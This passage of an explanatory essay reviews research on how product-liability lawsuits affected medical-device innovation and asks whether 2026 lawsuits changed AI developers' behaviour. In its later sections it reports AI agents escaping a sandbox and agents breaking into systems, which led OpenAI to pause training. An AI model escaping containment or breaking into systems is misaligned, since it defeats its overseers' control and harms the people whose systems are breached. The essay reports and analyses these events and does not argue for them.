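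Galasso and Luo found that the companies being sued became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of new devices in the same product category during the litigation, which lasted about seven years on average. Competitors' applications in that category also fell, by about half as much. Applications recovered around the second year after the litigation ended. They found no decline in nearby product categories and no slowdown in the companies' patents.

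They also concluded that devices introduced during and after the litigation were safer, because a smaller share of their reported problems involved death or injury. This evidence is weaker because they didn't know how many patients used each device, and doctors might have stopped using a controversial type of device on their sickest patients. Companies also filed more patents related to safety, which gives the conclusion some support.

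The companies probably delayed partly because they feared a new design would serve as evidence that the old one was defective. If AI developers had the same fear, a lawsuit could delay the improvements it was meant to encourage. But AI developers release new models far more often than device makers release new implants, and few could wait seven years. A safer testing system also doesn't need regulatory approval.

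The study supports Ramakrishnan's point that disclosure attracts lawsuits. The FDA normally publishes reports of problems with medical devices, but between 1999 and 2019 it let makers of about 100 types of device file summary reports that it didn't publish, and it received 5.8 million of these. More published reports made lawsuits more likely, but more unpublished ones did not. However, companies don't seem to have used the scheme to conceal the worst problems. Companies with more deaths and serious injuries filed fewer unpublished reports, partly because the FDA's rules restricted which serious cases they could include.

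Galasso and Luo also found that after *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the 2008 ruling on federal override of state liability, lawsuits over the devices it protected became less common relative to those over other high-risk devices. A federal law overriding state liability for AI could have a similar effect, which would reduce both the delays developers face and the pressure on them to make their products safe.

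Other studies suggest that the effect depends on who has to pay. In earlier work, Galasso and Luo found that when states reduced doctors' liability, patenting of medical devices fell compared with other states, apparently because doctors who feared lawsuits had created demand for safer equipment. But *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that a sudden increase in liability risk for suppliers of implant plastics greatly reduced innovation in implants. The suppliers had earned too little from implants to justify the risk, so large ones left the market.

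An AI developer could react like those suppliers. If it earns $12,000 a year from a small clinic but could owe millions for one mistake, it may refuse to serve clinics. This is less of a concern when the developer runs the agents for its own purposes, as OpenAI did in its July test, because it receives the benefits and can control the risk.

No comparable study of AI developers is known, and the first lawsuits over their agents' break-ins are only a few months old. The models by Chen and Gans help explain how developers might respond to liability, but they don't measure what developers have done.

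### Did the lawsuits of 2026 change anything?

OpenAI's decision to pause training its most capable models was much more likely a response to a new sandbox escape than to being sued. The pause began on 20 September, and a Fortune headline of 26 September reported that agents had escaped the previous weekend and that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time. Florida asked for its injunction on 28 September and LASST sued the next day, so neither could have caused the pause.

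Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report in which an OpenAI spokesperson says the company paused training after Florida's filing. This may only mean that the spokesperson spoke after the filing. The pause did come after Florida's original suit of 1 June, but that suit was about ChatGPT's conversations with users. No court ordered OpenAI to stop or resume training.

Fear of future lawsuits may still have influenced the decision. Fifteen state attorneys general had already told OpenAI to preserve its records about Hugging Face, and OpenAI's lawyers would have known how bad a second breach would look to a jury. But the company also had to worry about its reputation, its customers and possible new laws, and a pause would have helped with all of them.

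The timing better supports the idea that lawsuits changed chatbots. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT about a week after the Raine family sued in August 2025. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters that November, while Megan Garcia's suit was pending. Politicians, regulators and journalists were also pressuring both companies, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the lawsuits.

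The clearest known effect of the 2026 cases is a small one, the order requiring OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account closed. If Florida's or LASST's case reaches discovery, internal documents may show whether anyone at OpenAI mentioned legal liability before the company restarted its hacking test on 7 July or paused training on 20 September.
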